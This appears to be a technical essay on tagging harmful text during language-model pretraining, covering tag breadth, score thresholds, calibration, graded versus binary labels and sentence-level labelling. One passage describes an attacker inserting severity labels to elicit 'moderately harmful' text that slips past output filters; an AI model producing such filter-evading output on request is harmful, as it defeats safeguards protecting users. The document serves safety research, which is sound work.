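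The rubric flags three of the four passages, but two of the scores are uncertain. The score for the lynching passage depends on whether the scorer treats its two sentences as a brief mention of a crime or a detailed reference to one. The score for the friendly post depends on how the scorer reads level 4, which lists strong profanity, slurs and derogatory terms "directed at individuals or groups". If the quoted phrase applies only to the slurs and derogatory terms, the post scores 4. If it also applies to the profanity, friendly swearing falls outside level 4, and the nearest match is level 1, which includes mild swearing.

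### One tag or one for each kind of harm

Maini and colleagues use one tag for all unsafe text. A developer could instead use a separate tag for each kind, such as hate, fraud or sexual content. Suppose each harmful passage belongs to one kind $k$. After a single "bad" tag, the model's best prediction is an average over the kinds:

$$p(x \mid c, \text{bad}) = \sum_k p(x \mid c, k)\, p(k \mid c, \text{bad})$$

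The weights $p(k \mid c, \text{bad})$ depend on the corpus as well as the rubric. Mendu and colleagues found that sexual content made up more than half of the Toxic pages in Common Crawl, while the largest group in FineWeb was self-inflicted harm, at about 40 percent of Toxic pages. At the start of a page, the same tag would therefore most often indicate pornography in Common Crawl and material such as extreme dieting in FineWeb. Later in the page, the context usually makes the kind of harm clear, so the difference matters less.

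Separate tags give a developer finer control. A writing tool for crime novels could allow violence and still avoid sexual content, which a single tag cannot do. Separate tags are also easier to combine than a single tag is to split. A decoder like SafeBeam could add up the separate tags' probabilities and drop continuations with a high total.

The drawback is that some kinds of harm are rare. Only 0.2 percent of the Common Crawl pages were Toxic for hate and violence. If those pages are of average length, a corpus of 600 billion tokens would contain about 1.2 billion tokens from them, which is plenty, but the 3.32 billion tokens in the sentence-label experiment would contain fewer than 7 million. Castillo and colleagues discard features that are active in fewer than one in 100,000 segments. A narrow but serious kind of harm could fall below such a limit.

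Separate tags can also contain more errors. HarmFormer's F1 score was 0.91 for sexual content and 0.51 for hate and violence, but 0.85 for Toxic text as a whole, probably partly because a page in the wrong category still counts as correct once the categories merge. A single tag might also help with rare harms if the model transfers what it learns from common ones. None of these teams compared a single tag with separate tags in otherwise identical models, so it is unclear how much transfer to expect.

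Whichever the developer picks, changing it later is hard. Castillo and colleagues warn that a developer who chooses a few signals by hand and later needs others has to repeat the whole training process, which is one reason they use a large vocabulary. Keeping more of the scorer's output is a precaution that takes less work. Under the 0-to-5 rubric, the scorer already gives a short reason with every score, such as "hate speech" or "financial advice", but the single tag doesn't include it. If the developer saves those reasons, they can give the next model separate tags without scoring the whole corpus again.

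### How broad the meaning should be

The main argument for a broad tag is that it misses less. Maini and colleagues' rubric covers cases that a fixed list of categories can overlook. For example, a page of private phone numbers published without consent scores 5, but it doesn't clearly fit any of the five kinds of harm in Mendu and colleagues' scheme. If a missing tag means "safe", the model would learn to treat that page as ordinary text. A broad tag is also simpler to build and use because there is only one token to add and one probability to watch during generation.

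A narrow tag has a clearer meaning than a broad one. A developer who suppresses it knows roughly what the model will stop producing, and people who check the scorer's work have a definite question to answer. If a broad tag covers both mild swearing and death threats, suppressing it also removes harmless text, and a drop in tagged output may only mean that the model swears less.

A tag can cover many kinds of harm but apply only to text with harmful intent. For controlling what a model writes, the most sensible starting point seems to be one tag for text that promotes any kind of harm or gives instructions for it. Neutral discussion and friendly swearing would stay untagged, and the developer would delete weapons knowledge separately. News and history about hate and violence would be the hardest to label, so hand-checked examples would be most useful there.

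## Setting the score threshold

Once a scorer has applied the rubric to every document, the developer has to choose a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also tags more harmless text.

On a severity scale such as 0 to 5, the threshold also determines what counts as harmful, since a threshold of 1 includes mild swearing, unlike a threshold of 5. If the score is a probability, the threshold mostly determines how confident the scorer must be that a text is harmful. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) notes that when the Perspective classifier scores one text at 0.7 and another at 0.5, it is more confident that the first is toxic, but the first isn't more severely toxic.

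### Whether 0.3 means 30 percent

A scorer is *calibrated* if its scores match real frequencies, so that 30 percent of the documents scoring about 0.3 are harmful. A scorer can be calibrated on one kind of text and badly wrong on another. Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind used several methods to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic, then asked people to rate the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. For the most strongly detoxified models, the raters judged most of these continuations not toxic. Perspective had not changed, but toxic text had become rarer, so false alarms made up a larger share of the high scores. Detoxify's scores may be just as misleading on text unlike the online comments in its training data.

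The way a developer trains a scorer can also break calibration. Harmful pages are rare, so a classifier can get a low loss while missing most of them. Maini and colleagues therefore multiplied the loss on unsafe examples by a factor $\lambda$, which they set to 100 for their larger classifiers. With only two classes, a document whose true probability of harm is $p$ would then get the score $q$, where

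$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \lambda\,\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad p = \frac{q}{q+\lambda(1-q)}$$

With $\lambda = 100$, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1 percent, and a document with a true probability of 30 percent scores 0.98. The weighting doesn't have to make the ranking worse, but 0.5 is no longer a natural threshold. Maini and colleagues' classifiers choose among six levels, so the formula describes them only roughly.

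With calibrated scores, a developer can derive the threshold from the cost of each mistake. If leaving a harmful document untagged costs $c_m$ and tagging a harmless one costs $c_f$, it pays to tag whenever $p\,c_m > (1-p)\,c_f$, or

$$p > \frac{c_f}{c_f + c_m}$$

If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1.

### Choosing a cut from a hand-labelled sample

To choose a threshold, the developer needs a scorer that ranks documents well, even if its scores aren't calibrated, and a human-labeled sample of the corpus. The sample has to come from the corpus itself because a scorer that does well on other text can fail there, as Chen and colleagues found with their synthetic documents.

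A plain random sample is an inefficient way to estimate recall. If 3 percent of documents are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 30 harmful ones. A threshold that catches 27 of them has an estimated recall of 90 percent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 74 to 97 percent. It is better to divide the corpus into bands by score, label a few hundred documents from each band, and weight each band's results by its share of the corpus. Welbl and colleagues similarly oversampled high-scoring continuations for human rating, then used weights to correct for the oversampling.

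For each possible cut, the developer can then estimate three quantities:

- the flagged share
- the fraction of flagged documents that are harmful, called *precision*
- the fraction of unflagged documents that are harmful

The share of unflagged text that is harmful is the hardest rate to measure because it is small and applies to most of the corpus. If people check 300 unflagged documents and find nothing harmful, they can be 95 percent confident only that the share is below about 1 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.3 percent requires checking about 1,000 documents and finding nothing harmful.

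### A loose cut and a strict cut

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 30,000 are harmful. A loose threshold catches 90 percent of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. A strict threshold on the same scores catches 60 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent.

| | Loose cut | Strict cut |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful documents flagged | 27,000 | 18,000 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 48,500 | 4,850 |
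| All flagged documents | 75,500 | 22,850 |
| Harmful share of flagged documents | 36% | 79% |
| Harmful documents left unflagged | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Harmful share of unflagged documents | 0.32% | 1.2% |

The loose cut reduces the harmful share of text labeled "good" to 0.32 percent, about a ninth of the 3 percent in the whole corpus, while the strict cut reduces it by a factor of only about 2.4. But nearly two thirds of the documents that the loose cut labels "bad" are harmless. The corpus has 32 times as many harmless documents as harmful ones, so mislabeling even 5 percent of the harmless ones produces more false alarms than there are harmful documents.

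Which label needs to be clean depends on how the developer will use the tag.

When asked for "good" text, the model imitates the text that had that label in training, so any harm left in that text limits how harmless its output can be. The loose cut is better here because it leaves less harm under the "good" label. It also puts more harmless text under the "bad" label, but this does little direct damage because nobody asks for "bad" text.

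**Avoiding the tag during generation.** At each step, SafeBeam drops the half of the candidate continuations with the highest tag probability, whatever those probabilities are, so its results depend on whether the model ranks them correctly. With the loose cut, the model learns to expect the tag after many kinds of harmless text, and SafeBeam will avoid those too. A strict cut reduces this problem but leaves 12,000 harmful documents untagged, and the model learns from them not to expect the tag after similar text. SafeBeam therefore needs few false positives and reasonably high recall, which requires a better scorer.

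**Detecting harmful text.** If a developer uses the tag's probability to flag harmful model output, a tag that was also applied to harmless text leads to many false alarms. The developer can raise the probability required for a flag afterwards, but only a better ranking would separate harmful text from the harmless text that the scorer confuses with it.

A developer can also use both cuts, labeling documents above the strict one "bad" and those below the loose one "good", and leaving the rest unlabeled. Prabhumoye and colleagues left documents with toxicity scores between 0.1 and 0.5 unlabeled. In the example, 52,650 documents, about 5 percent of the corpus, would have no label. "Good" text would be 0.32 percent harmful and "bad" text 79 percent harmful. However, 9,000 of the unlabeled documents (17 percent) would be harmful, so the model would learn to associate missing labels with unusually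 harmful text.

The model's behaviour also depends on which documents the scorer gets wrong, which these calculations don't take into account. If the 48,500 false alarms were a random selection of harmless documents, they would mostly dilute the "bad" label, but if they were mostly about one subject, the model would learn that the subject is "bad".

### A threshold that labels most sentences "bad"

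Korbak and colleagues' table lists a toxicity threshold of 0.00056 for their sentence labels. Their formula labels a sentence "good" if its reward is at least the threshold. The reward is minus the toxicity probability, so it is never above zero, and no sentence could reach a positive threshold. The table evidently omits the minus sign, so "good" sentences are those with a toxicity probability of at most 0.00056. An outside reproduction of the experiment, described in *Model Card*, also uses 0.00056.

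This threshold is about 900 times lower than the usual cutoff of 0.5. If Detoxify were calibrated at such low values, a sentence at the threshold would have a 1 in 1,800 chance of being toxic. But scores this low are probably useful only for ranking sentences.

When readers asked about the labels online, Korbak and colleagues said that only about the safest 5 percent of sentences were labelled "good" and the rest "bad". A "bad" label therefore meant only that a sentence was not among the very safest, and an ordinary sentence about bin collection could easily get one.

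The released data contains 1,949,977 documents with a Detoxify score for every sentence, according to *Dataset Card for pile-pii-scrubadub* (the title seems to come from a related dataset about personal information). The card doesn't give the share on either side of the threshold, but anyone can calculate it exactly from the scores. The settings for a four-label trial, in *kejian/cpsc-debug*, suggest that many scores are clustered near zero, since three of the trial's cuts are at about 0.00060, 0.00066 and 0.00090.

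This is an extreme version of the loose cut. The "good" label is very clean, and the model had about 170 million tokens of "good" text to learn from, if those sentences were of average length. The "bad" label carries almost no information. Write $m$ for the average toxicity of all sentences:

$$m = 0.05\,m_{\text{good}} + 0.95\,m_{\text{bad}}, \qquad m_{\text{bad}} \le \frac{m}{0.95} \approx 1.05\,m$$

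The average toxicity of "bad" sentences can be at most about 5 percent above that of the whole corpus. Korbak and colleagues said that models given the "bad" label tended to write toxic text, but they didn't give a rate. A SafeBeam-style decoder would be nearly useless with these labels, because the model would predict "bad" before almost every sentence.

The low threshold worked for their purpose. The model's text stayed closer to GPT-3's than text from the other score-based methods did, even though putting a "good" label on only 5 percent of sentences could have made it narrow or strange. Leaving later sentences unlabelled during generation may have limited this effect.

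The threshold is easier to choose for some scorers. In the experiments on personal information and Python style, the score was the number of problems detected, and Korbak and colleagues set the threshold to zero. A sentence or line was "good" if the detector found no problems in it.

### How sensitive the results are to the threshold

Korbak and colleagues chose the toxicity threshold by training models with different values and comparing the toxicity of their output and their distance from GPT-3. In the conference version of the paper, the scale on their chart of such runs covers average scores from about 0.003 to 0.006 for training with labels and from 0.005 to 0.010 for filtering. Within the range they tried, the threshold therefore changed the result by roughly a factor of two, much less than the thirteenfold difference between training with labels and without them.

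The chart is weak evidence for any particular threshold, though. It marks higher thresholds with brighter colours but doesn't give their values, and its caption doesn't name the task. The main toxicity model scored 0.0011, which is below the bottom of the scale for labels, so the runs in the chart must have differed from it in some other way, perhaps by being shorter.

The thresholds also affect how to interpret the comparison between labels and filtering. Korbak and colleagues said they kept only the best 25 percent of documents when filtering and repeated them about four times. Discarding three quarters of the corpus is much harsher than removing only abuse. A milder filter might have reduced the model's ability less, but it might also have left more toxicity, since the researchers chose this cutoff by the same two criteria as the label threshold.

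### Scoring for recall

Maini and colleagues scored pages with both Qwen 2.5-7B and a small classifier, gte-base, and kept the higher score, so a harmful page passed as safe only if both missed it. They tested the scorers on educational web pages that GPT-4o-mini had rated, measuring recall at a threshold of 1, where any score above 0 counts as unsafe, and at a threshold of 3. The F1 score in the table measures how well each scorer picked the exact level from 0 to 5, averaged over the levels.

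| Scorer | F1 over six levels | Recall at a cut of 1 | Recall at a cut of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profanity checker | | 3% | 9% |
| Llama Guard | | 10% | 26% |
| gte-base | 0.41 | 77% | 68% |
| gte-large | 0.45 | 89% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.33 | 90% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 0.35 | 89% | 52% |
| Higher of gte-base and Qwen | 0.36 | 95% | 75% |

The first two are existing safety tools that give only a yes or no, and they missed most of what GPT-4o-mini rated unsafe. This reflects the breadth of the rubric as much as the quality of the tools, since a profanity checker isn't designed to flag medical advice.

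Combining the scorers helped less than it would have if their mistakes were independent. At a threshold of 1, gte-base missed 22.5 percent of unsafe pages and Qwen missed 10.6 percent. Independent mistakes would have left 2.4 percent of unsafe pages missed by both, but the actual figure was 4.6 percent. Some pages are hard for both scorers, and a third similar scorer might miss them too.

High recall can also come from flagging too much, since a scorer that flags everything has a recall of 100 percent. Llama 3.1-8B has the best recall at a cut of 3, but it often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that GPT-4o-mini and human reviewers scored 0. The combined scorer flags more pages than either of its parts, and Maini and colleagues acknowledge that it gives too many safe pages a score above 0. Its exact scores are also less accurate than those of gte-base alone.

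They accepted this because they wanted to keep harmful pages out of their safe training set, which corresponds to cleaning the "good" label in the example above. The tag used the same scores, but SafeBeam relies on the "bad" label, where false alarms matter more. A developer could keep the combined score for choosing safe pages and use a stricter rule for the tag, such as requiring both scorers to agree.

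The table is limited evidence about the tag for two reasons. Maini and colleagues give the 100-fold weight only for the larger classifiers, which include gte-large but not gte-base, the model they used for scoring. They also don't report recall at a threshold of 4, one of the plausible thresholds for the tag.

### What filtering experiments show about thresholds

Apart from Korbak and colleagues' chart, the most useful experiments on thresholds are those that filter training data. They can show how much harmful text scores above each threshold and what a model loses when that text is removed, but not what the model would learn if the text were kept and tagged.

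Welbl and colleagues removed documents from C4, a large web corpus, at three Perspective thresholds. The toxicity column gives the share of toxic prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5. The last two columns give the prediction loss on the least and most toxic test documents, where lower is better.

| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic continuation | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text |
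|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Removing the first 15 percent of documents lowered the toxicity rate by 24 points, while removing another 28 percent lowered it by only 7 more. Only about 0.6 percent of C4 scores 0.5 or higher, so even the mildest of these filters removed mostly text that Perspective rated as unlikely to be toxic. With the strictest filter, the model predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data, and its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent.

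Chen and colleagues found a better trade-off with their narrower target, weapons knowledge. They measured performance on a weapons test and on harmless tasks at different thresholds. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the multiple-choice weapons test fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Performance did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tasks. At the other thresholds, performance on prose, code, general knowledge and natural science also held up, but the mathematics results were too noisy to interpret.

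A threshold of 0.939 can't be compared directly with Korbak and colleagues' 0.00056, because the two come from different scorers with different targets, and neither can be copied to a new corpus. The share of data flagged and the precision are more useful to report, because other developers can compare them with their own.

### What a wrong tag costs

At the loose threshold in the example, a filter would discard 48,500 harmless documents that the model could still learn from if they were tagged instead. Tagging should therefore raise loss on toxic text much less than the filtering that Welbl and colleagues tested, although nobody has compared the two methods at the same thresholds.

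A wrong tag mainly affects what the model writes when a developer asks for "good" text. Suppose the scorer wrongly flags half of the harmless documents about some group. With the loose cut, 92.45 percent of all documents are "good", so the share of harmless documents about that group is $0.5/0.9245 \approx 0.54$ times as large among "good" documents as among all documents. The model still learns about the group, but it mentions the group about half as often when asked for "good" text.

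In Welbl and colleagues' tests, 30.2 percent of the supposedly toxic outputs from the most heavily filtered model contained the word "gay". Filtering also raised the loss more on text about women than on text about men, and more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. If the data were tagged instead of filtered, a model told to write "good" text would tend to avoid the same subjects and dialects.

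A missed document does about as much damage with tags as with filtering, because in both cases the model learns harmful text as if it were acceptable. False alarms do less damage with tags, so the threshold formula gives a lower value for tagging than for deletion. Korbak and colleagues' choices fit this pattern. They tagged 5 percent of sentences "good", while their filter kept 25 percent of documents. False alarms do more damage with a decoder like SafeBeam, so its threshold should be higher than for a model whose generation starts from the "good" tag.

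## Two labels or several

A single threshold turns every score into a yes or a no, so a low threshold gives mild swearing and death threats the same tag. A developer who wants the model to learn the difference needs more labels, each covering a range of scores.

### The options during training and generation

| Scheme | What the model sees in training | What the developer does at generation |
|---|---|---|
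| One tag | A label on harmful text only | Drop continuations after which the tag is likely |
| A pair | "Good" or "bad" | Start with "good" |
| Ordered levels | A level such as 0 to 5, some far more common than others | Ask for level 0, or drop continuations by predicted severity |
| Equal-sized buckets | One of several labels, each on the same amount of text | Ask for the best bucket |
| Raw numbers | The score itself, written as text | Ask for a low number |

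Maini and colleagues use one tag even though their scorer distinguishes six levels, and Sam and colleagues kept the single tag in 2026. Korbak and colleagues use two labels, "good" and "bad". They blocked both during generation in their toxicity experiment, but only "bad" in their Python style experiment. The model could therefore write "good" again before each new line of code, and they deleted those labels afterwards. A model trained with several levels could repeat level 0 in the same way.

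Prabhumoye and colleagues tested a pair of labels written as numbers, putting "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5" in front of a sample. Even a sample that scored 0.9 got "toxicity: 0.5". The training data didn't include "toxicity: 0.0" or "toxicity: 0.3", so it's unclear what the model would write after them.

Ordered levels let the developer move the threshold after training. As with separate tags for kinds of harm, a decoder like SafeBeam could add up the probabilities of the level tags after each candidate text $y$, here with a weight $w_k$ for each level $k$:

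$$\sum_k w_k\, p(\text{tag}_k \mid y)$$

If mild swearing and threats had separate tags, a developer could allow mild swearing without allowing threats by setting the weight for mild swearing to zero. With one tag, the developer has to decide before pretraining whether to allow mild swearing.

Asking a model for a level only works if it was trained on enough text with that label. If there was very little, the model may ignore the label or associate it with something incidental, such as the style of the one website that most of the examples came from. A level that is common overall can also be rare in a particular context. If one label describes a whole document, no correctly scored document that opens with a slur is at level 0. A developer who puts "level 0" in front of a user's abusive prompt is then asking for a combination that never appeared in the training data.

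### Equal-sized buckets in Quark

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) avoids rare levels by making them all the same size. The method fine-tunes an already trained model, GPT-2 large, on its own output. The model continues prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, and Perspective scores the results for toxicity. The researchers sort these samples by score, split them into five equal levels and put a token for the level in front of each sample. The model then trains on all five levels, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original GPT-2. It writes new samples after the token for the least toxic level, these join the pool, and the cycle repeats.

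The share of test prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 52.0 to 3.5 percent. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. Training on the best group alone reduced toxicity on the validation prompts further, from 3.5 to 1.4 percent, but it raised perplexity from 12.7 to 21.9 and made the text much more repetitive. Keeping the worse groups in training under their own labels evidently helped the model keep writing varied text.

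Lu and colleagues also varied the number of groups from three to nine. More groups led to less toxicity and slightly worse language. The drop in toxicity may not be due to the extra levels, because the best group also shrank from the cleanest third of the samples to the cleanest ninth. Two labels, with "good" on the cleanest ninth, might have worked just as well. Korbak and colleagues were stricter still, with "good" on only about 5 percent of sentences.

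Equal buckets are harder to make for web text, because most documents have the same score. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) scored a whole training set with the 0-to-5 rubric and, when a cutoff fell among documents with the same score, chose between them at random. If 80 percent of a corpus scores 0, four of five equal buckets would contain only zeros, so the labels on those four would not reflect any difference in score. One remedy is to rank documents by having a language model compare them in pairs, then divide the ranking into levels. *Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for five-level quality labels on small, curated datasets.

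### How much information a label can hold

If label $k$ appears on a share $p_k$ of the documents, the average information in a label is its entropy:

$$H(F) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

A two-way label that flags 5 percent of documents holds 0.29 bits, and a label for five equal buckets holds 2.32 bits, eight times as much. These are upper limits on how much the label can help the model predict a document. Spread over 1,000 tokens, 2.32 bits is only about 0.002 bits per token. Any benefit from more levels is therefore more likely to appear in the model's representations, or in how well a developer can steer the model, than in the average loss.

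Most of the 2.32 bits also have nothing to do with harm. Suppose 5 percent of documents are harmful and the scorer ranks them perfectly. They all land in the worst of the five buckets, where they make up only a quarter of the documents. Writing $h(p)$ for the entropy of a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, the bucket label provides

$$h(0.05) - 0.2\,h(0.25) = 0.286 - 0.162 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

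about whether a document is harmful. A two-way label with its threshold in the right place provides all 0.29. The other four buckets only sort harmless text into finer grades of harmlessness.

Severity levels avoid this waste because they keep the boundary at 5 percent and divide only the harmful documents. Four levels add at most $0.05 \times \log_2 4 = 0.10$ bits per document on average. The average is small because only one document in twenty is harmful, but the tag on a harmful document can carry two extra bits.

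### Whether scorers can tell the levels apart

Extra labels help only if they match real differences in the text. Suppose there are five equally common levels and the scorer labels half of the documents correctly. If its mistakes are always one level off, its labels carry 0.99 bits of information about the true level, out of a possible 2.32. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other four levels, they carry only 0.32 bits.

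With five ordered harm levels, getting about half of the labels exactly right is realistic. *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of images, user requests and model responses with five ordered safety labels. On a sample that people also rated, the labels matched the most common human rating in 52.5 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 83.8 percent. When people compared two items from neighbouring levels, they judged the item with the higher label to be riskier in only 61.8 percent of pairs, compared with 80.2 percent when the items were at least two levels apart. Based on these results, two or three well-separated levels look feasible, but five or six look optimistic. Maini and colleagues' combined scorer for web pages also often gets the exact level wrong, although it finds nearly all pages with any harm.

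Rare levels are especially hard to label accurately. Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000 belong at the highest level. A scorer that finds 80 percent of them and wrongly gives the highest level to 0.2 percent of the rest would apply that label correctly to 800 documents and incorrectly to 1,998. About 71 percent of the documents from which the model learns what the label means would therefore be mislabeled.

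Developers can't get around this by dividing a classifier's probability into buckets. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that compare web pages with a high-quality reference set. An ideal classifier of this kind ranks a page by how much more likely it is in the reference set than on the web. The researchers argue that on a true quality scale, training on cleaner text should give better results even on dirtier test text. They found this pattern when they deliberately mixed clean and dirty documents, but not in the subsets the classifier chose. Similarly, a toxicity classifier's top bucket may contain the text that looks most like its toxic examples, so a crude insult could easily rank above a quiet, credible threat.

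### Coarse and fine scores for educational quality

The closest controlled test of coarse against fine labels in pretraining used labels for educational quality, not harm. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus filtered for educational value. Each document had a score from an automatic rater. The coarse label was this score rounded to a whole number, and the fine label was the score times ten, giving values from 25 to 50. The table shows average accuracy on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning.

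| Label | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Coarse score | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Fine score | 47.3 | 46.8 |

A label's position matters because the model reads a label that comes before the text but has to predict one that comes after it. With fine-grained scores before the text, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match the unlabelled model's final result.

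Fan and colleagues suggest that finer scores before the text help the model represent what matters in it. To test this, they trained small classifiers to predict a document's topic from the activations in each layer. Both coarse and fine scores made the topic easier to predict than ordinary training did, and fine scores had a small but consistent advantage. For scores after the text, they suspect that predicting two digits takes up too much of the model's learning. The model trained with fine scores did predict them very accurately. Its activations were about as good as the coarse-score model's, or slightly better, for predicting quality, but they were worse for predicting topic, particularly in the early layers.

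The accuracy results behind these explanations are fragile. With scores placed before the text, about two thirds of the fine score's lead comes from one test, CommonsenseQA, where it scored 45.4 and the coarse score 41.0. With scores placed after the text, the coarse score's lead comes entirely from Social IQa, a test about social situations, where the model with fine scores got 36.5 and every other model in the comparison got at least 40. Coarse and fine were practically level on the other eight tests. The researchers averaged three runs only for setups that beat ordinary training, so the 46.6 for coarse scores placed before the text probably comes from a single run.

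The number of possible labels can't be the whole explanation either. Fan and colleagues also tried topic and format labels, which have 576 possible combinations. Placed in front of the text, these labels gave 46.7, no better than using no label, while fine-grained scores, with only 26 possible values, gave 47.3.

Nothing in the experiment corresponds to the boundary between harmless and harmful text. FineWeb-Edu contains only documents with a rounded score of 3 or higher, so the coarse label had only three values, all for fairly good text. The tests also measured knowledge, not whether the model writes better text when a developer asks for a high score. I take the experiment as a reason to try several levels, but not as evidence that they make a model safer.

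### Mild swearing, threats and "moderately harmful" requests

The case for severity levels is that some harmful text is much worse than the rest. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares models trained to give the safest useful answer with models trained mainly to refuse. A grader sorted the unsafe answers into four levels of harm, from negligible to high. Unsafe answers from the first group were more often at the lower levels. A simple count of unsafe answers would miss this difference, just as a single tag misses differences in severity within the training data.

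A developer who only wants to stop mild swearing from counting as harmful can raise the threshold for the harmful label. Severity levels are worth adding if the developer wants to treat mild and severe text differently and needs the model to learn both.

Tagging by severity level also leaves few examples for the most severe level, just as tagging by kind of harm leaves few for the rare kinds. The model then has to learn the most important tag from the fewest examples.

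Cumulative tags might reduce this problem. All harmful text would get the same general tag, and severe text would also get a second tag, so severe passages would still help the model learn the general tag. Wang and colleagues use a similar idea in their safety classifier, which estimates the probability that an item exceeds each level. Nobody seems to have tried cumulative tags in pretraining.

More levels also give an attacker more control. Someone who can insert labels could ask for "moderately harmful" text, which might be mild enough to get past an output filter and still do damage. Lu and colleagues propose deleting the learned representations of the bad labels before releasing a model, so nobody can ask for them. They expect this to make bad output less likely but not impossible. In models that use the same table to read and to predict tokens, the deletion would also remove the predictions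 that SafeBeam needs.

### Comparisons of binary and graded harm labels

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare binary and graded harm tags in pretraining. Wang and colleagues compared them for training safety classifiers, and found that going from two labels to five improved detection of unsafe content more than any other change they tested.

However, their levels don't measure severity directly. For requests and responses, the levels record how far three existing safety classifiers agreed, from unanimously safe to unanimously unsafe, so the middle level means "disputed" rather than "moderately harmful". The classifier may have benefited mainly from learning which cases were disputed. If so, the result supports leaving disputed pretraining text unlabelled, or giving it its own label, more than it supports tagging text by severity.

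A fair test for pretraining would keep the same documents under the harmless label in every model and change only the number of labels for harmful text. *Quark* compared three to nine groups without this control, so a cleaner best group could explain the whole result. Until someone runs this test, two labels are the sensible default. A third label for severe harm is worth adding if people can reliably distinguish severe harm in a hand-checked sample and the corpus contains enough of it.

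## Labelling sentences, chunks or whole documents

A developer must choose how much text each label covers. Shorter segments show the model more precisely where the harm is, while longer ones give the scorer more context and add fewer labels to the corpus.

### What a label adds at each sentence

A label in front of a document describes all of it, but the label helps prediction mostly near the beginning. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the document's sentences and $F$ its label. The chain rule for mutual information, which Castillo and colleagues apply to the tokens of a segment, gives

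$$I(X_1,\dots,X_n;F) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;F \mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1}) \le H(F)$$

Each term in the sum measures how much the label adds to the prediction of one sentence, given the sentences before it. If 5 percent of documents are flagged, the sum is at most 0.29 bits, however long the document is. If the first paragraph reveals the label with 99 percent certainty, the label can add at most 0.08 bits to the prediction of the rest of the document.

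A sentence label can mark a change that the context does not predict. Suppose a 40-sentence restaurant review is polite except for two randomly placed abusive sentences about the waiter. There are 780 possible pairs of positions, so accurate sentence labels provide $\log_2 780 \approx 9.6$ bits about where the abuse is. A document label doesn't show where it is. At best, the model can use the label to estimate that about one sentence in 20 is abusive. But sentence labels can also be redundant. In a thread where every sentence is abusive, the model can guess the next label from the previous one.

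If the developer labels the whole review harmful, the model trains on 38 harmless sentences under the harmful label. If the developer labels it harmless, the model trains on two abusive sentences as acceptable text. Models can learn even from short passages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Rathi and Radford, gives the example of GPT-2, which picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents.

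The table compares three segment lengths for the review, assuming 20 tokens per sentence and a scorer that makes no mistakes.

| Segment | Labels in the review | Harmless sentences labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 1 | 38 |
| 128-token chunk | 7 | About 4 if the abuse is in one chunk, about 11 if it is in two |
| Sentence | 40 | 0 |

Sentence labels take up the most space, since 40 labels make an 800-token review 5 percent longer.

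Sentence labels also give the model examples of harmless text right after abuse. In the review, after insulting the waiter, the writer usually returns to a polite sentence, which is labelled "good". The model can learn from this how to continue politely after abuse, which is useful when a user types insults. Accurate document labels never provide such examples, because a document containing abuse is never labelled "good". To use what the model learned from these examples, a developer would have to put the "good" label directly before the model's reply. Korbak and colleagues put it before the attacker's prompt instead.

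Document labels are simpler to use during generation because the developer puts just one label at the start, as in training. With sentence labels, the developer has to add a label before every sentence or leave the later sentences unlabelled.

### Harm spread over several sentences

Scoring sentences one at a time can miss harm that only appears when they are read together. For example, an invented document might say, "Write down when the neighbours leave for work. Find out which window they never lock. Bring gloves. Park in the next street." Together these sentences are a plan for a burglary, but a scorer that rates each sentence separately would pass all four because each is harmless alone. The model would then learn to write such plans when asked for "good" text.

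A single sentence can also be ambiguous without its context. "Send them all back" is harmless in a complaint about faulty kettles and hostile in a post about refugees.

Maini and colleagues prompted their rewriting model to make every sentence safe when read in isolation. This removes sentences that would be harmful if quoted alone, but the burglary plan would pass the same check.

The scorer can read more text than the label describes. For example, it could read a whole document and then score each sentence in context. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) does something similar in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on scores for its own output. The researchers ran Perspective again after each new sentence and rewarded the model for any drop in the toxicity score $s$:

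$$r_j = s(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - s(y_1,\dots,y_j)$$

Here $y_j$ is the latest sentence and $r_j$ is its reward. Training with these rewards reached lower toxicity in fewer steps than training with one reward for the whole text, and the output was more fluent.

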